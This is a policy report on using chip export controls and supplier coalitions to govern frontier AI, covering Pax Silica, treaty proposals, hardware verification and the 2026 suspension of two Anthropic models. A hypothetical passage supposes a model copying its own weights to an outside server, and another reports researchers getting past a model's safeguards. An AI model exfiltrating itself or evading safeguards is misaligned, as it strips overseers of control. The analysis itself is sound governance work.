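On 15 November 2026 ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the seven founders of Pax Silica plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) gives the State Department's account of the contents. The signatories agreed on a common way to identify two kinds of asset that need protection:

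- sensitive technologies, meaning goods, software, materials, know-how and manufacturing capacity that a hostile actor could steal or acquire for military, intelligence or economic advantage;
- critical infrastructure, such as ports, communications, energy networks and the digital platforms that manage them.

They also proposed five working groups on pro-innovation policy, adoption of advanced AI in important industries, supply-chain cooperation, "safe harbours" and security hubs for the supply chain, and security and resilience.

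Neither the Netherlands nor Germany was among the ten signatories. According to a machine-written summary on a Chinese finance site, 金融界's *美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》* (2026), both were expected to sign that week, together with Sweden and the European Commission. But Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), published on 3 December, still lists ten. If the Dutch have not signed, the common way of identifying sensitive technology does not yet include the country with the clearest chokepoint.

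### What is binding, and what there is on safety

None of the three texts is a treaty. The European Commission described the original declaration as a political statement with no legal force, according to a Euronews report cited by Tao. The San Francisco Declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines are not binding either, but its members write them into their own licensing rules, which the Pax Silica texts do not call for.

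| Text | Signatories | What it commits them to | Closest passage to AI safety | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pax Silica Declaration*, December 2025 | 7 at first, 25 by August 2026 | Cooperation on supply chains and investment security | "Trustworthy systems are essential" to security and prosperity | ITIF |
| *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, June 2026 | 35 by August 2026 | Pro-innovation regulation, wider access to compute | "Secure and trusted AI ecosystems" | ITIF |
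| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | 10 | A common way to identify sensitive assets, five proposed working groups | A working group on security and resilience | Times of Oman |

The funding is also uncertain. In March 2026 the State Department announced plans to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply. Bureaucracy Times could not establish from public records how much of that Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. According to ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, officials had yet to announce clear public-private partnerships, and concrete results by the first anniversary would make the initiative more credible.

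One project could be useful for safety later. In August the department invited bids to build a system in Panama that would check sensitive cargo against manifests, customs declarations and cryptographic records, and would speed up shipments that qualified. It offered up to $50 million, although the public listing showed total funding of $0. Governments that want to attach conditions to chips have to know where the chips went, and a system like this could provide that information. But customs checks end at the port, so they can confirm that processors reached the right company but can't show what the company trains with them.

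As the table shows, the governments have not defined "trustworthy", "secure" or "trusted" as standards that a developer could fail to meet. According to the State Department, the danger addressed in the San Francisco Declaration is that someone steals, disrupts or takes over the technology. The department now speaks of a "Super Intelligence" era, and the signatories want to protect the supply chain behind it. Model behaviour is not the stated subject of any of the five working groups, though the one on security and resilience could perhaps take it up.

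Many of these governments have dealt with model safety in other settings. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments including the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and China acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. In 2024 the United States, Japan, South Korea and several others formed a network of AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models. Neither initiative gives any government a say over who receives chips.

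### Three aims behind the word "security"

Governments have used chokepoints in the AI supply chain mainly to deny chips to a rival and to secure their own supply. Making frontier AI development safe is a different aim, although officials may describe all three as security. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) describes Pax Silica as an effort to build a coalition of trusted partners that can compete with China on AI supply chains, which combines the first two aims.

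To deny chips to a rival, a government has to know who is buying them, where they are going and how advanced they are. The American rules of October 2022 work this way. The policy succeeds if the rival ends up with fewer or worse chips.

Most of the Pax Silica texts are about securing supply, which calls for more factories, more suppliers and easier trade among partners. The effort succeeds if no single country can cut the members off.

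Safety requires governments to restrain whoever is building a dangerous system, including companies in their own countries. To do so, officials would need to know what a model can do, how well its developer protects it from theft, and what has already gone wrong with it, none of which appears on an ordinary export licence application.

The aims can also conflict. New factories and freer trade among partners give more developers the compute for large models, so a safety regulator has more to watch. Denying a country access to the supply chain gives it a reason to build its own, and no later safety condition could cover chips made there.

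Denial could plausibly still help safety. If fewer countries can train frontier models, fewer governments have to agree on how to do it safely, and the leading developers can slow down without being overtaken. Denial may also keep dangerous capabilities from a hostile military. But the benefit depends on whether the leaders use their advantage to improve safety. Export controls do not require this, and the June 2026 statement encourages the signatories to move faster.

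Even a perfectly enforced denial policy would leave three gaps. First, export licences apply when goods cross a border, so developers in the United States, where most of the leading ones are based, can buy chips at home without one. Second, a licence is normally a single decision made before delivery, but the risks arise later, as the buyer trains and releases models. Third, a government that refuses to sell on any terms cannot make supply conditional on good behaviour, because a buyer will accept inspections in exchange for chips only if it expects to receive them.

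### Proposals that tie chips to safety

*Chips for Peace* (2024), by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe, proposes that the United States and its allies commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing the benefits of safe systems widely (especially with countries that would otherwise miss out), and keeping non-members from undercutting the first two commitments. Export controls on chips and limits on renting compute through the cloud would support the third commitment. Sharing the benefits would give countries outside the group a reason to accept its rules. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered civilian nuclear technology to other countries.

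Belfield's paper proposes four institutions. One is the Secure Chips Agreement, under which a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation. The others are that agency, domestic regulation of frontier AI, and a joint project by the United States and its allies to train frontier models. Domestic regulation could require risk assessments, approval before large training runs, reports on how data centres use their chips, and checks before release. The agency would compare countries' rules, and the chip agreement would give governments a reason to keep to them.

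*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and recommends a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would let technical bodies decide when to pause AI development. Developers above a compute threshold would undergo audits of their models, information security and internal governance. A network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. The treaty is "conditional" because developers could continue as long as they passed.

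The strictest of the four comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone if built with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) sets out a draft agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, further training of existing models above 10²³ operations, and research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Owners would have to register any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 processors and keep it in a monitored facility.

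| Proposal | Who would join | What it controls | Threshold | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | The United States and allies at first | Frontier AI at home; chips and cloud compute abroad | Frontier systems, with no single number | Loss of access to chips and compute |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Any state whose regulation an international agency certifies | Imports of advanced chips | Very large concentrations of chips | No advanced chip imports |
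| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | States, working through AI safety institutes | Development of the largest models | A compute level that members can revise | An enforced pause in development |
| Superintelligence agreement | A coalition led by the United States and China | Training, chips and some research | 10²⁴ operations; 16 H100-equivalents for chips | Sanctions, and as a last resort sabotage or force |

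The figure of 16 chips looks tiny but follows from the training limit. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, so 16 of them perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶. Reaching 10²⁴ operations would take them

10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 62 million seconds,

or about two years without a pause. A smaller unregistered group would need even longer, so monitors could concentrate on larger ones. The training limit itself is severe. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, ten times higher, and uses that level to trigger extra duties, not a ban.

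All four proposals treat compute as a measure of danger, which is their main weakness. Better algorithms let a developer get the same ability from fewer operations. If efficiency tripled every year, roughly what Epoch AI estimated for earlier language models, a fixed limit of 10²⁴ operations would in three years allow models as capable as those that need about 2.7 × 10²⁵ today. Regulators could lower the threshold to compensate, but they would then regulate many more ordinary users. Scher and colleagues acknowledge, as Belfield does, that advances in development methods could weaken their agreement.

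The proposals differ most in which countries they leave out. The superintelligence agreement needs China from the beginning, because if only one of the two leading countries halted, the other would take the lead. O'Keefe's plan can start with allies, who already have power over most of the supply chain. It is the easiest to begin and the closest to the informal method, since its first and third commitments could be matching national rules with no treaty. Belfield's agreement and the conditional treaty both rely on international bodies with the authority and staff to audit, which a handful of governments cannot create through an informal understanding alone.

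### A conditional licence, step by step

Suppose the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan reach an unpublished understanding along O'Keefe's lines. Each will license large sales of AI processors, and of the equipment to make them, only if the buyer supplies evaluations of its most capable model, evidence that it can protect the model from theft, and prompt reports of serious incidents. A cloud company in a sixth country then orders 100,000 processors for an AI developer.

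Assume that each processor is as fast as an H100 and that 40 percent of its capacity does useful work. The time to train a model is

time = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × speed × share used).

A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. A buyer with these chips could train a model at ten times the EU's threshold in a month, so the five governments would want to examine the order.

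The US AI Diffusion Rule is a partial precedent for attaching safety conditions to chip exports. Companies that wanted many chips for data centres abroad could apply for a standing authorisation if they met security requirements and reported regularly to the Commerce Department. But these conditions were mainly meant to prevent theft and diversion, and buyers did not have to show that their models were safe. The US government dropped the rule before anyone could see how it worked in practice.

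The order would need a US licence under the foreign direct product rule, even though a Taiwanese foundry makes the processors. If the developer rented a data centre in Texas instead, the United States would have no export to license. Taiwan could still withhold the shipment, but the five states would probably exempt one another, as the United States did in 2024 for countries with equivalent controls. The scheme would then miss most of the leading developers. To cover them, each member would have to impose the same conditions on domestic sales. That would require legislation, and therefore a public debate that an informal understanding normally avoids.

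The members would also need to set a minimum order size for the rules to apply, and buyers could split orders to stay below it. The Diffusion Rule exempted orders of up to about 1,700 H100-class processors per buyer per year, so a buyer would have needed about 59 separate companies to collect 100,000 in a year. Officials could detect this splitting only if they compared records across all five countries.

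The most serious problem with using evaluations is that no agreed number separates a safe model from a dangerous one, whereas a lithography machine's overlay error can be measured against a threshold of 1.50 nanometres. Two competent testers could disagree about the same model because they chose different tasks or spent different amounts of time trying to draw out dangerous abilities. The cloud company also has no model of its own, and the model its customer plans to train does not exist yet, so officials would have to judge the developer's previous model and guess about the next one.

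Security is somewhat easier to grade. In 2024 the research organisation RAND described five levels of protection for model weights, based on how capable an attacker each level should withstand. The five governments could require one of these levels, but they would still have to decide who inspects the data centre and whether an inspector may come from a country with competing AI companies.

**Weighing the application.** Suppose the evaluations are mixed and the buyer's government is an important military partner of the United States. If members have agreed only to consider safety, each licensing office can reach whatever result its foreign ministry prefers. The nuclear suppliers' exemption for India shows that a powerful sponsor can override a written standard, and an unwritten one would be easier to override. The members could limit this discretion by agreeing on grounds that require a refusal,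 such as a failed security inspection, but they would lose some of the flexibility that makes an informal deal attractive.

If Washington refuses a sale to a cloud company, the company may look for a supplier in another member state. There are good reasons to keep its application confidential, since it contains trade secrets and perhaps details of how to misuse a model. But if the other members never learn of the refusal or the reasons for it, one of them may approve a similar sale in good faith. To prevent this, the five states could copy the Nuclear Suppliers Group's system of refusal notices and consultation without publishing anything. The buyer still could not correct a mistake in a test it had not seen, and other companies would not learn how to qualify.

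If the five instead approve the order in four deliveries of 25,000 processors, each dependent on good conduct, the run of 10²⁶ operations would take 116 days with the first delivery alone, instead of 29. The delay gives officials time to react but does not prevent the run. Smaller deliveries would give officials more control but make the group a worse supplier, which is a drawback if they want buyers to join willingly. Officials would also need some way to check how the company uses the chips between deliveries.

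**Reporting an incident.** Two months later, the developer finds that its model has copied part of its own weights to an outside server during a test. If it reports this honestly, it could lose the remaining 75,000 processors. That threat discourages the honest reporting that the governments want, especially for the most serious incidents. Aviation regulators face a similar problem and protect pilots who report certain mistakes promptly. The five could do something similar by penalising late or missing reports more heavily than the incidents themselves. They would also need a shared definition of an incident, because a company can truthfully call an event like this one a harmless test result.

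**Imposing a penalty.** Chips keep working after a supplier stops selling them, so the group can withhold the remaining deliveries and the next generation but cannot take back the first 25,000. Chipmaking equipment gives the group more lasting influence because it needs spare parts and visiting engineers. But the foundries that depend on this equipment do not train models, so the group would have to make them refuse uncertified customers. Taiwan and South Korea can already order TSMC and Samsung to do this under their own laws. Conditions on equipment would mainly add influence over foundries outside the group, and the most advanced of those are in China, to which members already refuse to sell the best machines.

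The five would also have to agree that a breach had happened, with no secretariat or court to settle disagreements. Any member that controls a whole step of the supply chain could stop deliveries alone. In principle, the Dutch or the Taiwanese could therefore enforce the rules against a company Washington favours, but Dylan's interviews about the 2023 equipment deal suggest that they would rarely try. Washington would therefore probably decide on politically important orders, whatever the evaluations had found.

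## Would anyone believe the promises?

If a group of governments supplies chips on safety conditions, its members must believe that each will stop its own firms from selling to a buyer the others have refused, since such sales would undo the refusal. Buyers must believe that they will be supplied if they meet the conditions and cut off if they break them.

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat needs an assurance, because a threat changes someone's behaviour only if they expect to escape the punishment by complying.

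Some simple algebra shows how much the assurance matters. Let V be how much more the group's chips are worth to a buyer than its next-best option, and let C be the cost of meeting the conditions. Let p be the chance that the group cuts off a buyer that breaks them, and q the chance that it supplies a buyer that meets them. Complying is then worth qV − C, and breaking the conditions is worth (1 − p)V, so the buyer complies if

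(p + q − 1) × V > C.

If the group punishes every breach (p = 1) but supplies only one in ten compliant buyers (q = 0.1), the incentive to comply is a tenth of V. If it punishes nine breaches in ten and supplies nine in ten compliant buyers, the incentive is eight-tenths of V. A better alternative, such as a good domestic chip, lowers V and so weakens the incentive.

### What can stand in for a published text

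Outsiders cannot hold a government to the terms of an unpublished understanding, and even the participants may interpret those terms differently, as American and Dutch officials did over ASML's licences in 2023. No independent body counts the shipments, so a member that suspects cheating has to rely on its own intelligence or wait for trade statistics.

Governments can make their promises somewhat more believable by accepting losses before they ask others to. The United States did this in October 2022, when its chip export controls hurt American firms. A government that planned to cheat would have little reason to start by hurting its own firms. But accepting losses first only shows what a government intends at the time, and a later administration may not want to continue.

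Published national rules last longer and give partners something to check. But a rule like the Dutch order of 2023 shows only which machines need a licence, not how the minister will decide each application.

Members could cover that gap by exchanging licence data confidentially. The nuclear suppliers already report refusals to one another. A chip group would also need to share approvals, including quantities and customers, because its members would worry most about what their partners were letting through. With that information, Washington could have objected to the ASML machines before they shipped.

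None of this would do much to reassure buyers, which cannot see the shared data and must judge the group by how it has treated other buyers. The American record matters most because the United States controls more steps of the chain than any other member and can extend its rules to the rest.

### The reversals on Nvidia's chips

Nvidia designed the H20, a processor for the Chinese market, to stay within the American export limits. The Trump administration required a licence for it anyway in April 2025, which stopped sales, but agreed in July to let them resume. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) attributes the reversal to personal lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who argued that the United States gains if China depends on American chips. Security experts and former officials from Trump's first term protested to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that the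 decision to resume sales was "a strategic misstep".

Within about three months the administration had weakened both the assurance and the threat. Nvidia had kept to the published limit and still lost its sales. The ban then ended even though China had not changed its conduct on safety or security, so Beijing could reasonably treat the next ban as negotiable too.

In December 2025 Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into law in January. Officials would now review license applications case by case instead of presuming denial. According to JD Supra, the policy covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000, more than four times the 4,800 threshold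 in the October 2023 US rule.

Chinese buyers had to have export compliance procedures, including screening their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips' performance and security. Because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, the government can collect its fee as a tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way to China. Officials still apply a presumption of denial to re-exports and to transfers within China (Covington 2026). These conditions don't cover the models that buyers train, but in form the arrangement is the closest thing yet to conditional supply of advanced chips.

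The United States approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people, that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, had pressed staff to speed up approvals. The obstacle then came from Beijing, which admitted the first H200s in August 2026 under its own import licences, according to James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Each company's American allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

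By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, and several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of the licensed chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October and then stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not say why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

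A buyer can satisfy the supplier's conditions and still not receive the goods, because its own government can block the purchase. Beijing wants to reduce its dependence on American technology, and after the H20 episode it had good reason to doubt that the supply would last. A group that offered China chips in return for safety rules would face the same doubt.

Allies could draw a different lesson. Washington pressed the Netherlands and Japan to give up sales of chipmaking equipment to China on security grounds, then allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China for a fee. The administration argues that the H200 is no longer Nvidia's best product and that controls should change as technology does. Kessler said in a Bureau of Industry and Security statement that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". That argument may be sound, but a Dutch minister could make a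 similar one for selling older lithography machines to China.

### The directive that switched off two models

In June 2026 the United States applied an export control to AI models themselves. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. It released Fable to the general public with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of cyber-defence partners.

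On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own employees, could use either model. Lutnick gave no reason and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's account in News Times (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases but said this action lacked a transparent process grounded in technical facts.

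The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past some of Fable's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same flaws. Kessler told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", and that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was responsible for the assessment work. The letter contained no such evaluation, so customers and foreign governments had little to go on beyond the company's own account.

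The legal basis was also new. Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the bureau tell a single company privately that it needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for using rules about foreign military intelligence to require licences for every foreigner in the world. It also points out that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. A bill to give the department power to control such use was still before Congress. A customer with staff in Canada sued.

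The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the controls on Mythos, and on 30 June the department lifted the rest. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The company also promised to give the government early access to test future models and to tell it quickly about serious ways round its safeguards.

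The directive was a very believable threat. A single letter took a model used by hundreds of millions of people off the market in one evening, and the developer responded with stronger safeguards and a promise of more testing. Kessler told the committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary testing arrangements that Trump had set out on 2 June. The episode is the best evidence so far that a government can use export controls to obtain safety measures, but the government acted alone, against a company under its own jurisdiction.

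The directive made assurances less credible. It affected foreign customers who had broken no rule and treated allied governments the same as adversaries. The French AI and Digital Council, a government advisory body, stressed in *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) that the suspension was unilateral and came without notice. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, called it "another wake-up call" for Europe. Politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France used the suspension to argue for independent European AI, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026).

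In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (2026), Cameron Kerry compares the embargo with Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about American surveillance. Kerry, who was acting commerce secretary when the leaks came out, recalls that European customers began to look for alternatives to American technology and that distrust outlasted years of reforms. A short embargo could have a similarly lasting effect, especially since the Commerce Department can withdraw access again. Omran Sharaf, a UAE foreign ministry official, told Axios (*Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026) that partners wanted to apply similar standards together "rather than having something that gets imposed".

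Each sudden cutoff helps rivals by making suppliers that Washington cannot cut off more valuable. Chinese developers publish the weights of some strong models, and customers who have downloaded the weights can keep using them whatever any government decides. William Reinsch, a former export-control official, argues in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that overly strict American controls have encouraged foreign competitors before, for example in night-vision equipment and communications satellites. More foreign competition means a lower V in the buyer's formula.

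Joining an American-led group has not guaranteed access either. On 15 November 2026, the day Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced new chip controls. They require licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in those countries, but Singapore's own companies are not, even though Singapore was a founding signatory of Pax Silica.

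Washington may also want more in return for the same uncertain access. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) discusses a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters, that would tell governments that signing Pax Silica is a commitment that rules out "duplicative initiatives". The declaration they signed contains no such condition. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

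### What governments can check today

Smuggling is the reason for Singapore's new licence requirement. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four federal cases since 2025 in which shell companies and false paperwork were used to move hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China. In November 2025 the Justice Department charged four people over 400 A100 processors that it said had gone to China, and over an attempt to send 50 H200s and ten H100 supercomputers. On 8 December, the day Trump announced legal H200 sales, it unveiled a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s.

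The Justice Department is also leading a criminal inquiry into Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company that Nvidia stopped selling to in June 2025, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Nvidia chips also reached Chinese universities on American blacklists, according to Yang's *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (2026).

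Court cases reveal only the smuggling that investigators catch. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Partners in a chip agreement would need a narrower range to know whether smuggling was a nuisance or a large part of China's supply.

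The Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency responsible, is small. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that the bureau had asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. That $122 million is about a twentieth of what Nvidia earned in a single quarter from licensed sales of H200-class chips to China. The bureau had not added a name to its blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

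Money would not solve every verification problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 technical methods for monitoring, verifying or limiting how people use AI chips, and concludes that export controls depend on abilities that the controls themselves do not provide. Officials would have to confirm who is using a chip after it is sold and for what purpose, detect chips that pass through third countries, and stop restricted buyers from renting equivalent computing power or combining many weaker chips.

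Ansari's ratings of the monitoring methods show how far governments are from being able to do this:

| Method | What it can reveal | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' billing and usage records | How many chips a customer rents, and for how long | Usable now | Misses private data centres and work split among providers |
| Software that recognises AI training | Whether a job is AI training, with 95% accuracy in tests | Usable now with cooperative providers | Nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate disguise |
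| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who is renting, and who owns them | Near-term | A refused customer can try another provider or country |
| Power monitoring | That a large cluster is running | Usable now for rough detection | Cannot by itself tell AI training from, say, climate simulation |
| Meters built into chips | How much computation each chip has done | Needs research | No working prototype |

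Cooperative cloud companies could already supply useful evidence, so an agreement among allies could begin with billing records. Checking an unwilling government is much harder and probably requires meters inside the chips. Ansari cites an estimate that these would take 18 months to four years to develop and that the chips would take another four years to spread, or five and a half to eight years in total. According to the study, that is about as long as chipmaking is likely to stay concentrated enough for such hardware rules to work. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record its operations, but they were designed for debugging, and an owner who controls the chip's firmware could tamper with them.

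Location is easier to verify than use. In a 2024 proposal by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a trusted server sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply that takes t seconds comes from a chip no farther away than

distance = 200,000 km per second × t ÷ 2.

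If a reply arrives within 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 kilometres. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A smuggler cannot speed up a reply, although anyone who extracted the key could answer from a different machine. A slow reply does not prove smuggling, because networks are often congested. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built software that estimates location in a similar way, but the software is optional, so smugglers will not install it.

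Even a perfect location check would miss remote use, because a Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia that are where the exporter said they would be. The November 2026 rule addresses this by requiring a licence for chips bound for any data centre that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. That is roughly 750 H100s, at about 16,000 units each. The licence requirement depends on what the seller knows about the data centre's customers. Sellers could learn this from the operators' billing records, but only if the operators share them honestly.

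### Whether secrecy can help

Some political scientists would reply that secrecy can make promises more credible. James Fearon argued in 1994 that other states believe public threats because leaders lose support at home if they back down. Shuhei Kurizaki's *Efficient Secrecy* (2007) argues that publicity also makes it harder for the other side to give way, so a private threat can succeed where a public one would provoke defiance.

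The 2023 equipment deal fits Kurizaki's argument, because private negotiation let the Dutch and Japanese governments present their controls as their own decisions. A public ultimatum might well have turned the Dutch parliament against the controls.

The H20 is a partial test from the opposite direction, because Lutnick explained the American concession on television, saying the aim was to sell China enough chips that its developers would "get addicted to the American technology stack". According to Phenomenal World, the remark so angered Chinese officials that they told developers not to buy the H20, and a few weeks later China's internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips. A quieter offer might have gone better, although Beijing's restrictions on the H200 suggest that China would have limited imports anyway.

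Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was also private, but only for hours, because the company had to tell its customers why the models had disappeared. Privacy may have made the quick settlement easier, since neither side had spent long defending a public position. It also meant that foreign users did not know what would restore their access. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the administration increasingly makes major policy through letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to everyone.

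Secrecy seems to help governments reach a bargain but does little to reassure buyers, who need to know the terms before they spend money to meet them. Governments could negotiate in private and still publish the conditions for supply, as the Commerce Department did for the H200. Companies would then know how to qualify, though they would still have to trust officials to approve the order.

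## Would such coordination last?

A government keeps an informal promise as long as it expects to gain more from keeping it than from breaking it. No court enforces the 2023 equipment understanding, so it depends heavily on this calculation. The calculation changes when the market closed off by the restrictions grows, when China learns to make the restricted goods, or when the strongest member asks for more. In 2026 the US Congress was considering the MATCH Act, which would turn American requests into a legal deadline for the Netherlands and Japan.

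### When keeping a promise pays

Game theorists study such promises as repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice every year. Suppose a member earns C in each year that it cooperates by refusing to sell. If it breaks its promise, it earns a larger amount, D, for one year by taking the orders the others turned away. The other members then stop cooperating too, and it earns a smaller amount, P, in every later year. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be how much the member values a gain next year compared with the same gain today.

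Cooperating for ever is worth C + δC + δ²C and so on, which adds up to C ÷ (1 − δ). Breaking the promise is worth D + δP ÷ (1 − δ). The member therefore keeps its promise if

δ ≥ (D − C) ÷ (D − P).

If C is 3, D is 5 and P is 1, the threshold is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. A government that values next year's gains at least half as much as this year's will cooperate. If the rival's market then grows so that a year of unrestricted sales earns 9, the threshold rises to 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75.

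The chokepoint itself may also disappear. Suppose a government has a weight of 0.9 and its chokepoint has a 20 percent chance each year of becoming obsolete, after which the government's past behaviour no longer matters to anyone. Its effective weight is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so it keeps its promise when the threshold is 0.5 but breaks it in the larger market, where the threshold is 0.75. It would cooperate there only if the yearly chance of obsolescence were below about 17 percent.

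These numbers are invented, and no ministry could supply real ones, because the main benefit of cooperating is security rather than money. The model also assumes that everyone notices a broken promise immediately. If a breach stays hidden for two years, the cheating state collects D twice, and the threshold rises from 0.5 to its square root, about 0.71. Such a delay is realistic, since the American complaints about ASML's shipments in 2023 came months after the sales had begun to climb.

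Governments are also not single players with a fixed view of the future, since ministers change and companies lobby them. The model's punishment is implausibly harsh too. Ending cooperation for good would hurt the members who impose it, and nobody abandoned the equipment understanding over the ASML shipments. Finally, passing the test shows only that cooperation can survive, because if every member expects the others to sell, each does best by selling too.

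### The price of lost sales

China's share of ASML's revenue was 33 percent in 2025, according to AlgeriaTech, and the company expects about 20 percent in 2026. Demand from AI has more than made up for the drop. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports record third-quarter sales of €11.7 billion and a net profit of €5 billion, up from €2.1 billion a year earlier.

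The Netherlands can more easily refuse sales to China while factories elsewhere want every machine ASML can build. In a slump, Chinese orders might be the main ones left, and a Dutch minister who kept refusing them would have to explain the job losses at home. Refusals during the present boom are therefore weak evidence that the Netherlands would keep refusing in a slump.

The MATCH Act would put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), which cites the newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad. JP Morgan has cut its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent because it expects Chinese demand for the company's less advanced tools to dry up if the bill passes, according to *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (Darroch, 2026).

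American toolmakers have a different grievance. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are not allowed to service equipment in China's advanced factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron are. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* puts income from this work at as much as 25 percent of an allied firm's total. That figure is too high for ASML if all its Chinese business, including new machines, brings in about 20 percent of its revenue. The difference in treatment still gives American firms a reason to lobby for tighter rules on their rivals or looser rules on themselves.

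### How fast China is replacing foreign tools

China's progress varies greatly between steps of the supply chain. ChinaTalk judges that Chinese etching and deposition tools are already good enough, or nearly so, for making advanced chips, although they may process fewer wafers an hour and Chinese firms would struggle to build enough of them quickly. Lithography is much further behind. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine, which produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip.

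In the model's terms, the yearly chance of obsolescence is high for etching and deposition and much lower for lithography. A coalition that relied on lithography would probably last longer than one that needed every kind of equipment, and it would need fewer governments.

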